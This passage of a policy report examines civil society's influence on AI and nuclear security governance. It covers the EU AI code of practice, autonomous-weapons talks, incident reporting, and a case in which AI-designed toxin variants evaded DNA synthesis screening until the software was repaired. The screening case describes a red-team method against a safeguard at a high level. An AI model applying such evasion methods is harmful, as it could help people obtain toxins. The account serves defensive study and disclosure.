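The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail on how. A code of practice fills in the details. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting process, which began in September 2024. They included companies, academics, civil society groups and rights holders such as publishers. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code in July 2025, about two months late. Participants could comment on each draft and attend meetings, so most of them had more involvement than a consultation offers but less than a seat among the drafters.

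A few people from outside industry had much more influence because they helped draft the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against severe risks. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Their appointments probably advanced civil society's concerns more than hundreds of written comments could.

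Groups working on severe risks wanted developers to look for dangerous abilities before release, let independent experts test their models, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Much of this remained in the final text. Signatories must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

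The four risks are weak evidence of civil society's influence, because the Act's introductory text already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. External testing is better evidence, because the Act allows developers to do the testing themselves, and industry groups objected that the code asked for more than the law did. But the chairs may have wanted external testing from the start, so one would need their internal drafts to know whether the comments persuaded them.

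Human rights groups did less well. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process in 2025, complaining of industry influence and a lack of protection for reliable news. Civil society groups did not all want the same thing, and those worried about catastrophes were competing with those worried about discrimination for space in the same document.

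Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers had better access. Developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could attend only large online meetings, where they could do little more than vote for questions. The European Commission was open about the workshops, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and promised to share the minutes.

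There is a good case for such meetings, because drafters need to know whether a developer can carry out a measure. But civil society groups had no equivalent meetings, and a chair who hears one side explain its difficulties at length may come to see those difficulties as the main problem. The Commission could have offered independent experts workshops of the same length on the same clauses.

Better access did not give the companies everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Some critics thought the final text was too weak. Both they and Meta had a reason to complain whatever the text said, so their opposing objections are not evidence that the drafters found the right balance.

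### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already bans blinding lasers. Non-governmental groups can attend open sessions, speak and circulate papers. But only states make decisions, and they do so by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that all the others support.

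The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups launched in 2013, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and requires human control over the rest. One of its members, the British group Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" that year, and many governments were soon using it. Because the phrase is distinctive and its author is known, its spread is better evidence of influence than a general similarity of views would be. The claim that the campaign shaped the vocabulary of the talks therefore reaches level 2.

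States share a vocabulary but have not agreed on the substance. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its own 2012 policy. By 2025 the negotiators' working text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the US language with a reference to control. Such wording helps states keep talking, but each can read it as support for its existing policy.

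The main military powers resist a ban. Some argue that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and that a more precise weapon could kill fewer civilians. They also doubt that rivals would obey a ban that would be hard to verify. The campaign replies that a machine cannot make the legal and moral judgements that the laws of war require, and that it is unclear who is responsible when no person chose the target. Better accuracy would address some of the concern about civilian deaths, but not the objection about responsibility.

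Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where states vote and none has a veto. In December 2024, 166 states backed a resolution calling for further talks in New York, with three against and 15 abstaining, but such resolutions are not binding. Under the convention, the negotiators' mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, which also works by consensus.

The other option is a separate treaty among willing states, which is how campaigners and sympathetic governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, but it made mines less acceptable and most countries gave them up. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia moved to leave the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might similarly influence many states in peacetime but lose members when they feel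 threatened.

### The UN's dialogue on AI

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. It excludes military AI, so it cannot replace the talks on autonomous weapons, but it can deal with the misuse of commercial models.

Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive of Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, co-led the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016. Its partners now include civil society groups and universities as well as companies, so it is a borderline case under the definition of civil society used here. Its ties to both industry and civil society may help it bring them together, but it should not count as a representative of industry's critics.

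The only detailed account of the theme's work considered here is by its co-leads, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) reports that 170 countries took part, alongside industry and civil society. The co-leads want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols and report incidents. They also propose a common safety baseline built from existing frameworks, and a formal channel to bring the findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI into the next dialogue, in May 2027.

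These are the co-leads' recommendations, and the 170 countries did not necessarily agree to them. A co-lead has more influence than an ordinary participant, since she can help decide which points the discussion returns to. If governments adopt the channel between scientists and diplomats in 2027, an evaluator could easily check whether this influence mattered by looking for the proposal in papers from before July 2026. If it was already there, Finlay helped promote the idea but did not originate it.

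### Pressure from outside

Groups can also refuse a seat, or give it up. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the French group Sortir du nucléaire left an EU forum on nuclear energy, saying that industry dominated it and that its discussion papers had ignored the scientific literature they submitted. Friends of the Earth Europe's *NGOs walk out of industry dominated nuclear talking shop* says they would still talk to officials and companies directly and act as watchdogs. Leaving made sense if their presence was mainly lending the forum credibility, but it meant they could no longer object to its papers from inside.

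Outside pressure can change security even when the people applying it have no official access. After peace activists broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in 2012, the US agency responsible carried out several thorough reviews there and elsewhere, which Bunn and Roth say led to various improvements. No working group could have demonstrated the weakness so convincingly, but the activists took a serious risk of being shot and went to prison.

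AI campaigners have pressed from outside for measures that a drafting group would probably rule out at the start. In 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The code of practice, by contrast, is written on the assumption that companies will develop such models, and sets out how to do so more safely.

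The strongest argument for making a moratorium global is that no company would have to stop while its rivals continued. The main difficulty is enforcement, because governments would have to agree on which models to cover and then detect secret training in countries that may not allow inspections. A moratorium would also delay benefits, for instance in medicine. Supporters can answer that the delay is justified if the danger is grave enough, so the dispute is partly about the size of the risk.

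On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. In its newsletter *AISN #86*, the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

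Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. On this view, a company that stops alone gives up its influence without making the world safer. Critics reply that every leading developer can say the same, and that each one's progress then gives the others a reason to hurry. Both arguments have some force, but Anthropic's depends on whether it behaves better than its rivals and whether they follow its example. Its retreat from the pause commitments weakens the case that rivals will follow, because it suggests that Anthropic has yielded to competition more than it has influenced its competitors.

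The statement is consistent with the ratings that put Anthropic ahead of other developers, since the safest company in a dangerous industry may still be unsafe. The signatures are also hard to interpret because the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and these two groups would presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

Participation and pressure can support each other. The Center for AI Safety has campaigned against Anthropic, but it also helped to build the virology test that the company ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. Officials and companies may also find a moderate proposal more attractive when the alternative is a public fight. But combining participation and pressure makes credit harder to assign. In September 2026, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora noted that several leading chief executives were publicly calling for slower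 AI development. Campaigners might have influenced them, but so might their companies' own test results, fear of regulation or the hope of slowing their rivals.

### What research says about influence

For *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed more than 400 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) active in five international bodies and interviewed officials from those bodies and from governments. They found that NGOs gained influence mainly by giving officials useful information in exchange for access to policy-making.

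The finding fits the cases above. BNFL could use the observation about who played the attackers because it was specific and concerned something the company controlled. However, the study measured influence by asking the NGOs how much they had. A group that overrates itself may exaggerate both the value of its information and its influence, which would make the two seem more closely connected than they are. Officials might also ask for information from groups that are already influential. On the scale used here, the survey collects hundreds of level 1 claims, which are good evidence of which groups feel influential but weaker evidence of which ones are.

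Other researchers compare what each group wanted with the outcome. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) did this for 70 European legislative proposals in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* and found that business was less successful than citizens' groups, largely because companies were often defending existing rules against changes that the Commission and the European Parliament wanted.

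This method does not rely on groups' praise of their own work, but it measures how close the outcome is to what a group wanted, not how much the group influenced it. Suppose external testing of AI models is scored from 0 (none) to 100 (every model), and the score would stay at 0 without a new rule. A civil society group wants 100, a company wants 20, and officials settle on 60. Compared with having no rule, the result is 60 points closer to the group's goal and 20 points further from the company's, so the group seems to have won and the company to have lost. But if the officials had planned to choose 90 before anyone lobbied them, the company may have moved the result by 30 points and the group by none.

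A study of the EU code would therefore need the drafters' starting position as well as the final text. The three published drafts make this easier than usual. For each change between drafts, a researcher could find out which participants had asked for it and whether the chairs had already planned it. Changes that only one side requested would be the most informative.

### Who is missing

Taking part takes time and money, even when attendance is free. The BNFL security group required about 18 days of meetings over 14 months, and members circulated roughly 150 documents. The Environment Council paid for travel and accommodation and ran a fund to support participants, but some still found the help insufficient. CAG Consultants noted that overburdened organisations struggled to supply representatives, which could lead to a small elite attending every such process.

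Following negotiations in Geneva is especially expensive for a group in Nairobi or Dhaka. Few such groups can spare someone for several weeks a year, and a visa refusal can undo months of preparation. As a result, groups from rich countries often speak for people elsewhere. Sometimes they do it well, but they may overlook problems they do not have. For example, a European group might concentrate on how to regulate AI developers, while a group in a country with no AI developers may care more about whether its regulator can get answers from foreign ones.

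Some of the people most affected by a decision live outside the country that makes it. Members of the BNFL security group raised the worries of countries along the shipping routes, such as whether anyone could salvage a lost cargo. Those countries had no seat of their own, and OCNS expected to decline most of their invitations. AI creates the same problem on a larger scale, since someone can use a model released in California to help plan an attack in any country.

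Inviting more groups is not enough if organisers want them only to pass on a message. A February 2025 meeting on nuclear power in Africa recommended that civil society organisations "amplify key messages from regulators" (Wilton Park, 2025). This may help the public understand what a regulator does, but the groups themselves are still only being informed. A group that repeats a regulator's messages will also find it harder to criticise the regulator later. The meeting's call for groups in richer and poorer countries to share expertise is more promising, particularly if the partners in poorer countries help choose the questions.

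Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund, similar to the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money attend the UN dialogue. A pooled fund is better than sponsorship by a single company or government because no one donor can threaten to stop paying for a critic to attend. It should also pay for time to read the drafts and consult people at home. Otherwise, more countries will attend, but the groups that can afford full-time staff will still write most of the comments.

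## Sharing lessons so that mistakes are not repeated

Officials often write new rules after something has gone wrong, but a lesson can fail to reach the people who need it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve before it did serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by 28 March 1979. That day a relief valve stuck open on another of the company's reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

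Learning from such an event takes several steps, and an outside body with no stake in the event can help with each.

| Step | How it can fail | What a neutral outside body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | Nothing broke, so staff treat a near miss as a success | Tell staff what to look for, or ask for records |
| Report it | Staff fear punishment | Accept reports in confidence |
| Remove sensitive detail | The report still helps attackers, or leaves out too much to be useful | Edit the report with the site's security staff |
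| Find the cause | Managers blame one employee and stop looking | Compare similar events at several sites |
| Turn the cause into advice or a fix | The advice is too vague to follow | Draft it with operators and try it out |
| Spread it | Only the site concerned hears about it | Send it to competitors and other countries |
| Check that practice changed | Everyone assumes that someone else has checked | Survey or test the sites a year later |

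The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had found the cause of the Davis-Besse incident and written the advice, but the lesson was lost because the company failed to share it. Outside bodies are probably most useful for getting events reported and spreading the lessons, because staff may tell an outsider what they would hide from a regulator, and an outsider can pass a lesson between competitors. They can also help an organisation notice an event, as when Anthropic came across a fourth security incident while assembling transcripts for METR. But they cannot order a plant to change its procedures, and they need the plant's consent to check whether it has done so.

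Removing sensitive detail from shared lessons matters more for security than for safety. A warning about a faulty valve can go to every plant with little risk, but an account of how someone got past an AI-controlled camera could help the next intruder until every site with that camera has fixed the problem.

### Confidential reports and public databases

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

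The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA money.

People who send in a report give their names so that NASA's analysts can phone them with questions. The analysts then remove the names and other identifying details. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

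Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, a public database that Partnership on AI helped to launch in 2020, but its editors work mostly from news stories. The OECD has a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

| | Public AI incident databases | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly researchers and members of the public, using news stories | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics who were involved |
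| Protection | No legal protection for insiders | NASA removes names, and the FAA usually waives penalties |
| Who analyses | Editors and software | Aviation specialists who can question the person reporting |
| What is missing | Near misses, events at secret sites and inside evidence about causes | Events that nobody chose to report, and the power to order a fix |

The databases are useful for tracking harms the public can see, such as deepfakes, but not for most of what might go wrong at a guarded site. Suppose an engineer at a nuclear plant asks an AI assistant for a pump's pressure limit, gets the wrong number and notices the error in time. The plant may record the mistake, but journalists are unlikely to hear about it, even though every other plant with the same assistant would benefit from knowing.

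A non-profit could collect such reports, but only the regulator can offer the protection used in aviation, a promise not to penalise the people who report. A court might also order the non-profit to hand over its files unless a law protected them. A workable system would probably combine a written promise from the regulator with a separate body that receives and edits the reports.

There is little evidence that reporting systems prevent repeat events. Flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft and training also improved, and after the Dulles crash the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The number of reports is not a good measure either. If staff at a plant report ten AI errors one year and 30 the next, the tool may have become worse, or staff may have begun to trust the reporting system.

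In a 2016 study of US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. Airlines did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of danger. This suggests that someone has to explain why a near miss was dangerous, not just file it. The study compared airlines' responses to different kinds of events, so it does not show how much NASA's system contributed.

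The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. In 2015 Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey reviewed 43 studies of hospitals' incident-reporting systems. They found some evidence that the systems led to changes in procedures, but little evidence that patients fared better. A nuclear regulator setting up a system for AI incidents should therefore decide at the start how it will check whether plants act on the reports.

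### Learning from industries that adopted AI sooner

Nuclear plants can also learn from mistakes made in other industries. In their January 2026 report for the VCDNP, Case Lackner and Zarka argue that the nuclear sector's slow adoption of new technology gives it this opportunity. They want policymakers to set up systematic exchanges with other parts of the energy sector and other critical infrastructure sectors.

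They say sharing lessons would be especially valuable in three areas. The first is the role and qualifications of the person who supervises an AI system. Supervisors must know when to distrust the system, and even a well-trained supervisor may be too slow when a decision has to be almost instant. The IAEA's guidance on security culture dates from 2008 and does not yet cover how staff work with AI. The second is how to protect data and comply with national rules on who may hold it. The third is how to establish that AI systems and networked sensors are trustworthy enough for uses where a failure could be very serious.

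Case Lackner and Zarka warn that the nuclear sector must adapt these lessons carefully because its risks and rules are unusual. For example, a bank can accept that its AI system will miss some fraud because it can refund the customers. The bank's method for choosing an acceptable error rate would not suit a system that helps protect a reactor, but its experience of how staff respond to frequent false alarms might be useful.

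The opportunity is also shrinking, because the operators of most US reactors accepted AI tools during 2026 and are now making their own mistakes as well as learning from other people's. This gives countries more reason to follow Case Lackner and Zarka's April 2025 recommendation that they share case studies on AI and nuclear security. A regulator would learn more from a case study of a real installation than from general advice, provided that the operator and an editor could agree on what to leave out.

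### A proposed observatory for nuclear AI

Sharing lessons about AI tools requires knowing who uses them and for what. In April 2025, Verma and Williams, who work at universities in the United States and Australia, proposed an AI observatory for the nuclear sector to collect this information. They modelled it partly on an existing observatory for gene editing.

The observatory would start with an annual international survey of researchers, practitioners, regulators and students, followed by interviews. A public website would present the results, track new rules and explain the subject to general readers. Workshops would bring nuclear and AI experts together with members of the public, and participants in the last workshop would try to agree on norms for using AI. Verma and Williams also suggest exploring a confidential review board for uses that companies cannot disclose, which would publish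 only recommendations and summaries of trends.

Verma and Williams's main argument for starting early is that decisions can contribute to an accident decades later. At Fukushima, the builders settled the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and both made the 2011 accident worse. Verma and Williams think today's choices about AI could have similar effects. They are particularly concerned about plans to reduce staffing at plants, which would reduce human error but leave fewer people to improvise when something unexpected happened.

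The survey would fill a gap, but it would show how people use AI, and not necessarily what goes wrong. People who are proud of their AI projects may also be more likely to respond than people whose projects failed. Verma and Williams would understandably let respondents describe proprietary systems in broad terms, but such descriptions would rarely show why a system had failed. The observatory could address this by asking every respondent about one error that someone caught in time.

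Publishing the results would also require care, because a list of which plants use which AI tools could help an attacker. The confidential board could publish totals by type of tool and send specific warnings directly to the plants. In the table's terms, the observatory would then help with noticing, editing and spreading, but regulators would still have to check whether plants had changed anything. In April 2025, all of this was a plan for the next phase of the two researchers' work.

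### The World Institute for Nuclear Security

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which opened in 2008, already spreads lessons about protecting nuclear sites. Operators are often reluctant to discuss security failures, even with each other. WINS partly avoids this problem by collecting good practices, which people can describe without revealing where a weakness was.

The certificate that managers receive for completing its training shows that they have learned the material, but not that their sites are better protected. Collecting only good practice is also a weakness, because a guide that recommends checking contractors' laptops is easier to ignore than an account of how one laptop shut down a plant.

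WINS held a two-day online workshop in December 2024 on how AI could strengthen the security of nuclear facilities. Case Lackner and Zarka cite it as one of the efforts to meet a fast-growing demand for information. Judging by its title, the workshop was mainly about AI as a tool for defenders. Case Lackner and Zarka say operators and regulators still need guidance on several subjects, including how AI affects the risk from insiders and how to test AI systems installed at a plant. WINS would be well suited to write guides on both, because it has a network of security managers who could try out a draft. To find out whether a guide worked, WINS could ask the managers which procedures they had changed because of it, then ask a sample of them for the old and new versions.

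### A flaw in DNA screening

The best-measured example of this kind of learning comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order carry out DNA synthesis screening, partly by using software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. DNA carries the instructions for making proteins, some of which are poisons. AI tools can now design versions of a protein whose sequences no longer closely resemble the original, so the software may miss them.

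In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to design thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin, entirely on computers. When DNA companies ran the designs through their screening software, almost all of them passed. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz mentions two companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, puts the number of companies at four.

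Horvitz and Wittmann shared the result with only a few companies and officials. According to The Tech, a White House biosecurity official held up the paper at the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably should not distribute it. The team then borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find an unknown flaw often keep it secret until a fix is ready.

The makers of the screening software had a first fix within two weeks, Wittmann said in the podcast. It worked on ricin, but the team did not know whether it would work on other proteins, so they expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work to test the software and improve the fixes.

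Around July 2024, the team told DNA companies about the flaw through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members in ten countries. The team told them at the same time where to get the updated software. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium and works for Twist Bioscience, said members were grateful to hear about the problem only once they could fix it.

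Some of those companies had used the software for about nine months without knowing it had a flaw. The delay was probably still justified, because telling dozens of companies in 2023 would have made a leak more likely, and most of them could not have repaired the software themselves. But anyone else with the same free tools could have found the flaw during those months. Computer security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish a flaw even if it has not been repaired. A fixed date for telling all the companies privately would have given the team a similar reason to hurry without informing attackers.

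### How well the repair worked

The team published the full results in the journal *Science* on 2 October 2025. Before the repair, one screening program caught only about 23% of the altered designs, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). After most of the software makers issued upgrades, the programs caught 72% on average.

The *Science* paper's other main figure is that the repaired programs caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers identified these designs by using computer predictions to estimate which altered proteins would keep roughly the same shape as the original, since a protein's shape largely determines what it does.

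Later accounts often leave out this qualification. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the repaired software caught 97% of AI-made variants. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* likewise reports that the software missed about 3% of variants. A reader of either would think the software catches nearly everything.

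Both figures can be true. Suppose half of all the designs were likely to work (an invented share for illustration). If the software caught 97% of that half and 72% overall, it caught 47% of the other half, because (97 + 47)/2 = 72. Missing designs in the other half matters much less if they would not work, but that depends on the predictions being right.

The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the predictions are uncertain. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, examined the question in a laboratory with harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), describes the results as reassuring. The design tools may not yet be able to design a protein that still works and differs enough to get past the repaired software.

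Detection rates also leave out false alarms. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them is dangerous, and its software wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to check about 2,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one, and they might become careless. Dangerous orders are rare in practice. Diggans told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins, so nobody can measure the repair's value by counting the attacks it stopped.

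In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues published a harder test of four repaired programs that took false alarms into account. Two did well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both did better. They concluded that the software works against widely used design tools, but would fail if future tools could design working proteins that had very little in common with natural ones.

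For the harder test, the researchers used only designs from the original project that at least three of the four programs had already caught in full. The test therefore shows that the programs could still recognise designs like these under more difficult conditions. It provides little evidence about designs that the programs had missed before, or about those that newer AI tools could produce.

The evidence that the repair improved detection comes closer to level 4 on the scale than the evidence in any other case considered here, because the researchers ran the same designs through the old and new software. It falls short of level 4 because the research team included people from Microsoft, the DNA companies and the makers of the software, so the comparison was not independent. The comparison also cannot show how long the flaw would have lasted without the project. Someone else would probably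 have found it eventually, because the design tools were free, but that person might not have wanted to fix it.

Better software also helps only if companies use it and act on its warnings. Microsoft says that companies have adopted the repairs globally, but Ticong reports that some DNA sellers do not screen orders at all. The earlier test purchase by MIT researchers showed that orders can get through for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2024 US policy would have required researchers spending federal money to buy DNA only from companies that screen, but Diggans said in late 2025 that the government was rewriting it. Even a strict version would not cover customers who spend their own money.

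### How IBBIS controls access to the data

Wittmann said that the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent a year and a half or more of the two years deciding what to publish and how. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full openness, so that others could check and extend the work. Other experts warned of an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm.

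In December 2024 the team released an early version of the paper with many details removed. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first manuscript it received because it was too vague for other researchers to repeat the work. Peer reviewers wanted some of the details that the team had withheld.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that NTI helped to set up, provided the solution. It holds the sensitive material and decides who may see it. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, describes three levels of material: the altered protein sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the computer code. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, the applicant signs an agreement that includes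 a duty of confidentiality. Rejected applicants are told why and can reply.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The rules also allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. *Science* accepted this arrangement, which Microsoft believes is a first for a leading journal. The published paper contained much more than the early version, but Alexanian said people who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found even the early version more convincing than other papers on the subject, because it included real data.

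The companies did most of the work of finding and fixing the flaw, so civil society deserves only part of the credit for the repair. IBBIS's clearest contribution was making publication possible. That claim reaches level 2, because *Science* rejected a version of the paper without IBBIS's system and then accepted one with it. A company that held its own data would have a reason to refuse its critics. A university or government agency might have done the same job as IBBIS, though some foreign researchers might not want to apply to a US agency.

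IBBIS is not entirely neutral either. Alexanian co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft, which led the research, paid for the system. A scientist who suspects the detection figures are too high must therefore ask an organisation involved in the research for the data to check them. The expert committee reduces this problem, and IBBIS could reduce it further by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses and why. It could also have people unconnected to the project decide requests from critics.

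### Keeping the repair up to date

Diggans wants researchers to repeat the whole test every six months, because the design tools in the original project were already two years old when the paper came out. No organisation has a duty to do this. IBBIS wants to give AI developers a way to warn the makers of screening software before publishing a discovery that could defeat it. This would help with new tools but not with those already in use.

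People who worked on screening also disagree about where to put the next safeguards. Jaime Yassif of NTI told reporters that developers should build protections into AI design tools. Wittmann prefers measures elsewhere, such as checks on customers. He points out that a person can look at a picture and see that an AI model should not have made it, but cannot tell this by looking at a protein. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, worries instead that attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes, which would not need to order DNA from a company that screens.

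NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026) partly answers Wittmann's objection. It draws on interviews with more than 20 experts and recommends controlling who can use a tool, with stricter limits on riskier ones, while keeping access fair for legitimate scientists. Such controls do not require the tool to recognise a dangerous protein. However, they cannot help with tools that anyone can already download, which were the kind that exposed the flaw in 2023.

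NTI also runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together AI developers, scientists, biosecurity specialists and officials from different countries to reduce the biological risks of AI. NTI recommended such a forum in 2023, before the screening flaw became public. The forum gives these groups a place to keep working together between emergencies, but meetings alone would not show whether the repaired software still works.

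The forum could organize the regular test that Diggans wants. Its members could choose researchers with no stake in the screening software to test it against the latest design tools twice a year. The software makers would receive the details immediately, and IBBIS could hold them for other approved researchers. The public would see only each program's detection and false-alarm rates, before and after any fix.

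## Secrecy, access and money as limits on what groups can do

Most civil society work on security needs information, access to people and systems, and money. Someone else usually controls these, often the organisation that a group wants to examine. For example, a twice-yearly test of DNA screening software would need sensitive data, the cooperation of the software makers and funding.

### Classified, commercial and dangerous information

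Governments classify information, and people who reveal it can go to prison. US law is especially strict about nuclear weapons. It treats data on their design as secret no matter who produced it, so a researcher can get into legal trouble without ever seeing a secret document. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

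AI developers protect their secrets mainly through contracts, which they can waive whenever they like. This makes a company's secrets easier to negotiate over than a state's, but the contracts can also silence people who would otherwise warn outsiders. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

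There may be no law or contract that covers an information hazard, so the group has to decide for itself what is too dangerous to publish. AI makes this decision harder. In the discussions that Case Lackner and Kara held, experts worried that a frontier model could help an attacker by "filling in" redactions, the passages blacked out of a public document, perhaps partly by using documents about other plants with the same design. Before publishing a redacted report, a group could test the redactions by asking a capable model to reconstruct the missing passages, preferably one running on the group's own computers.

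### Clearances and other remedies

Outsiders can get around secrecy in several ways, but each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | An expert can see classified plans and test results | The government can restrict what the expert publishes |
| Tiered access | Vetted people see more than the public does | Whoever does the vetting can exclude critics |
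| Redacted report | The public gets the conclusions and some evidence | Readers cannot check what is missing |
| Legal protection | Researchers can test a system without fear of a lawsuit | It binds only those who promise it |

Bunn and Roth report that a few civil society experts in the United States have held clearances, either to consult for government or industry or to take part in legal cases about classified security issues. A cleared expert can learn whether a suspected weakness is real, but may then be able to say less about it, because publishing a guess based on public documents, which the expert could do before getting the clearance, might now confirm a secret.

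Some people with access must also submit their writing for official review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from the book, although the government had not claimed that it contained classified information.

The National Academies' study of spent nuclear fuel shows what security clearances can achieve. Congress requested the study after the attacks of September 2001, and the committee delivered a classified report in July 2004. The public version did not appear until April 2005, after a long argument with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over what it could contain. The committee found that an attack on a storage pool could, under some conditions, start a fire and release a great deal of radioactive material. It also found that secrecy seemed to discourage the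 NRC from sharing information with the companies that ran the plants. A group without clearances could have suspected both problems but would have struggled to establish either. A small watchdog would also have lacked the Academies' request from Congress.

Organisations that let outsiders review them often keep the right to block the report, as Anthropic did with METR's October review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert inspects 100 sites, half of which have adequate security. The expert approves 45 of the 50 adequate sites, mistakenly approves ten of the others, and fails the remaining 45. If the owners block every failing report, the public sees 55 approvals, of which 45 (82%) are correct. The veto does not change that share, so each approval is as trustworthy as it would be without one. But the public does not see the 45 failing reports, 40 of which correctly identify inadequate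 security.

Only five of the 45 sites whose owners stayed silent (11%) are adequate, so readers can treat an owner's silence as a warning, but only if they know that an inspection took place. A group that has to accept a veto should therefore at least insist on announcing the inspection before it starts.

The British Nuclear Fuels security group proposed tiered access for classified evidence, and IBBIS uses it for data on DNA screening. Tiered access works best when the person deciding who is given access has no stake in the findings, because critics are more likely to accept a refusal from an independent committee than from the company they are criticising.

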